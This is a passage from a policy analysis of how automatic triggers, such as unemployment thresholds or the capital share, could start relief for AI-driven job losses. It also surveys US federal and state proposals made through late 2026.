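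| Wyden bill: 52 weeks of unemployment benefits | 8.5 | No | No | 2 of 4 |
| Anthropic framework: expanded income support and retraining | About 10 | No | No | 2 of 4 |

No level of unemployment separates AI from other causes, because the study's scenarios raise unemployment by less than a typical recession does. Every ordinary recession would trigger the low thresholds, while the job losses in both scenarios would be too small to trigger the high ones. A rule based on rapid increases would not solve the problem either, because unemployment in scenario 3 rises by only about 0.1 percentage point a year for a decade.

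Requiring unemployment to stay high for two quarters filters out brief jumps but delays help in a real emergency. In April 2020, unemployment suddenly rose above 14 percent, but under the Schatz rule the response could not have started until the end of September. The existing Extended Benefits program, which dates from 1970, has a similar weakness. Anthropic notes that the program's triggers can take effect late and unevenly across states, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions.

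The harm from a false alarm depends on which policy it triggers. Longer unemployment benefits would help people in a recession, whatever its cause. A tax increase is riskier. Under the Casar bill, a banking crisis could trigger higher taxes on AI companies even if AI had not eliminated any jobs.

Data revisions are a smaller problem for the unemployment rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics updates its seasonal adjustments every year, which typically changes a month's rate by about 0.1 point. If the agency first reported unemployment at 5.6 percent for two quarters and later revised one of them to 5.5, the response would have started by mistake. Congress could avoid disputes by specifying that the first published figures count.

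A trigger based on the capital share would be much less reliable. If Congress set the threshold at 45 percent, the trigger would already have gone off under the BLS figures for nonfarm businesses, which put labor's share at 54.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and so leave 45.4 percent for capital. But the capital share is only about 30 percent after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. A temporary surge in profits could also push the share over the threshold, and statisticians often revise their estimates of profits.

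A better statistic for job losses might be the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job. It falls when people stop working, whether or not they look for another job, and an aging population affects it much less than it affects the figure for all adults. Recessions would still lower it. Anthropic uses unemployment as its main trigger but would also watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of income.

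### What governments have done since July 2026

Since Dynan and colleagues published their study, no government appears to have adopted the kind of insurance program or trigger they suggest, but the number of proposals in the United States has grown quickly. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on the subject in the year to mid-March 2026. By the end of June, Brookings (2026) called the many proposals "a soup, not a plan".

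Since then, Democrats have introduced or drafted several larger bills. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). The Wyden bill comes closest to the study's idea of an automatic trigger for helping workers. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December.

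The bipartisan proposals are more modest. The Banks bill calls for better data on AI and jobs and a study of a rapid retraining program. Better data would make it easier to wait, because Congress would see problems sooner. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit covering 30 percent of what companies spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee each year, Osmonbekov reports.

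States are also considering early action. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefits and require 90 days' notice when AI leads to more than 25 layoffs, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. Officials would have to decide whether AI had caused each layoff.

One federal program that predates the study resembles its idea of individual share ownership. The program puts money into investment accounts for newborn children, so it will do little for anyone who loses a job in the next decade. Anthropic would like to extend the accounts to adults in occupations exposed to AI.

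In November, the Trump administration proposed making unemployment benefits harder to keep. Under the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), states would generally have to require recipients to complete at least five job-search activities a week. The department says the rule would reduce inconsistencies between states and ensure that benefits go to people actively looking for work. The public can comment on it until early January 2027. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, which Equitable Growth also published in November, argues instead that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today.
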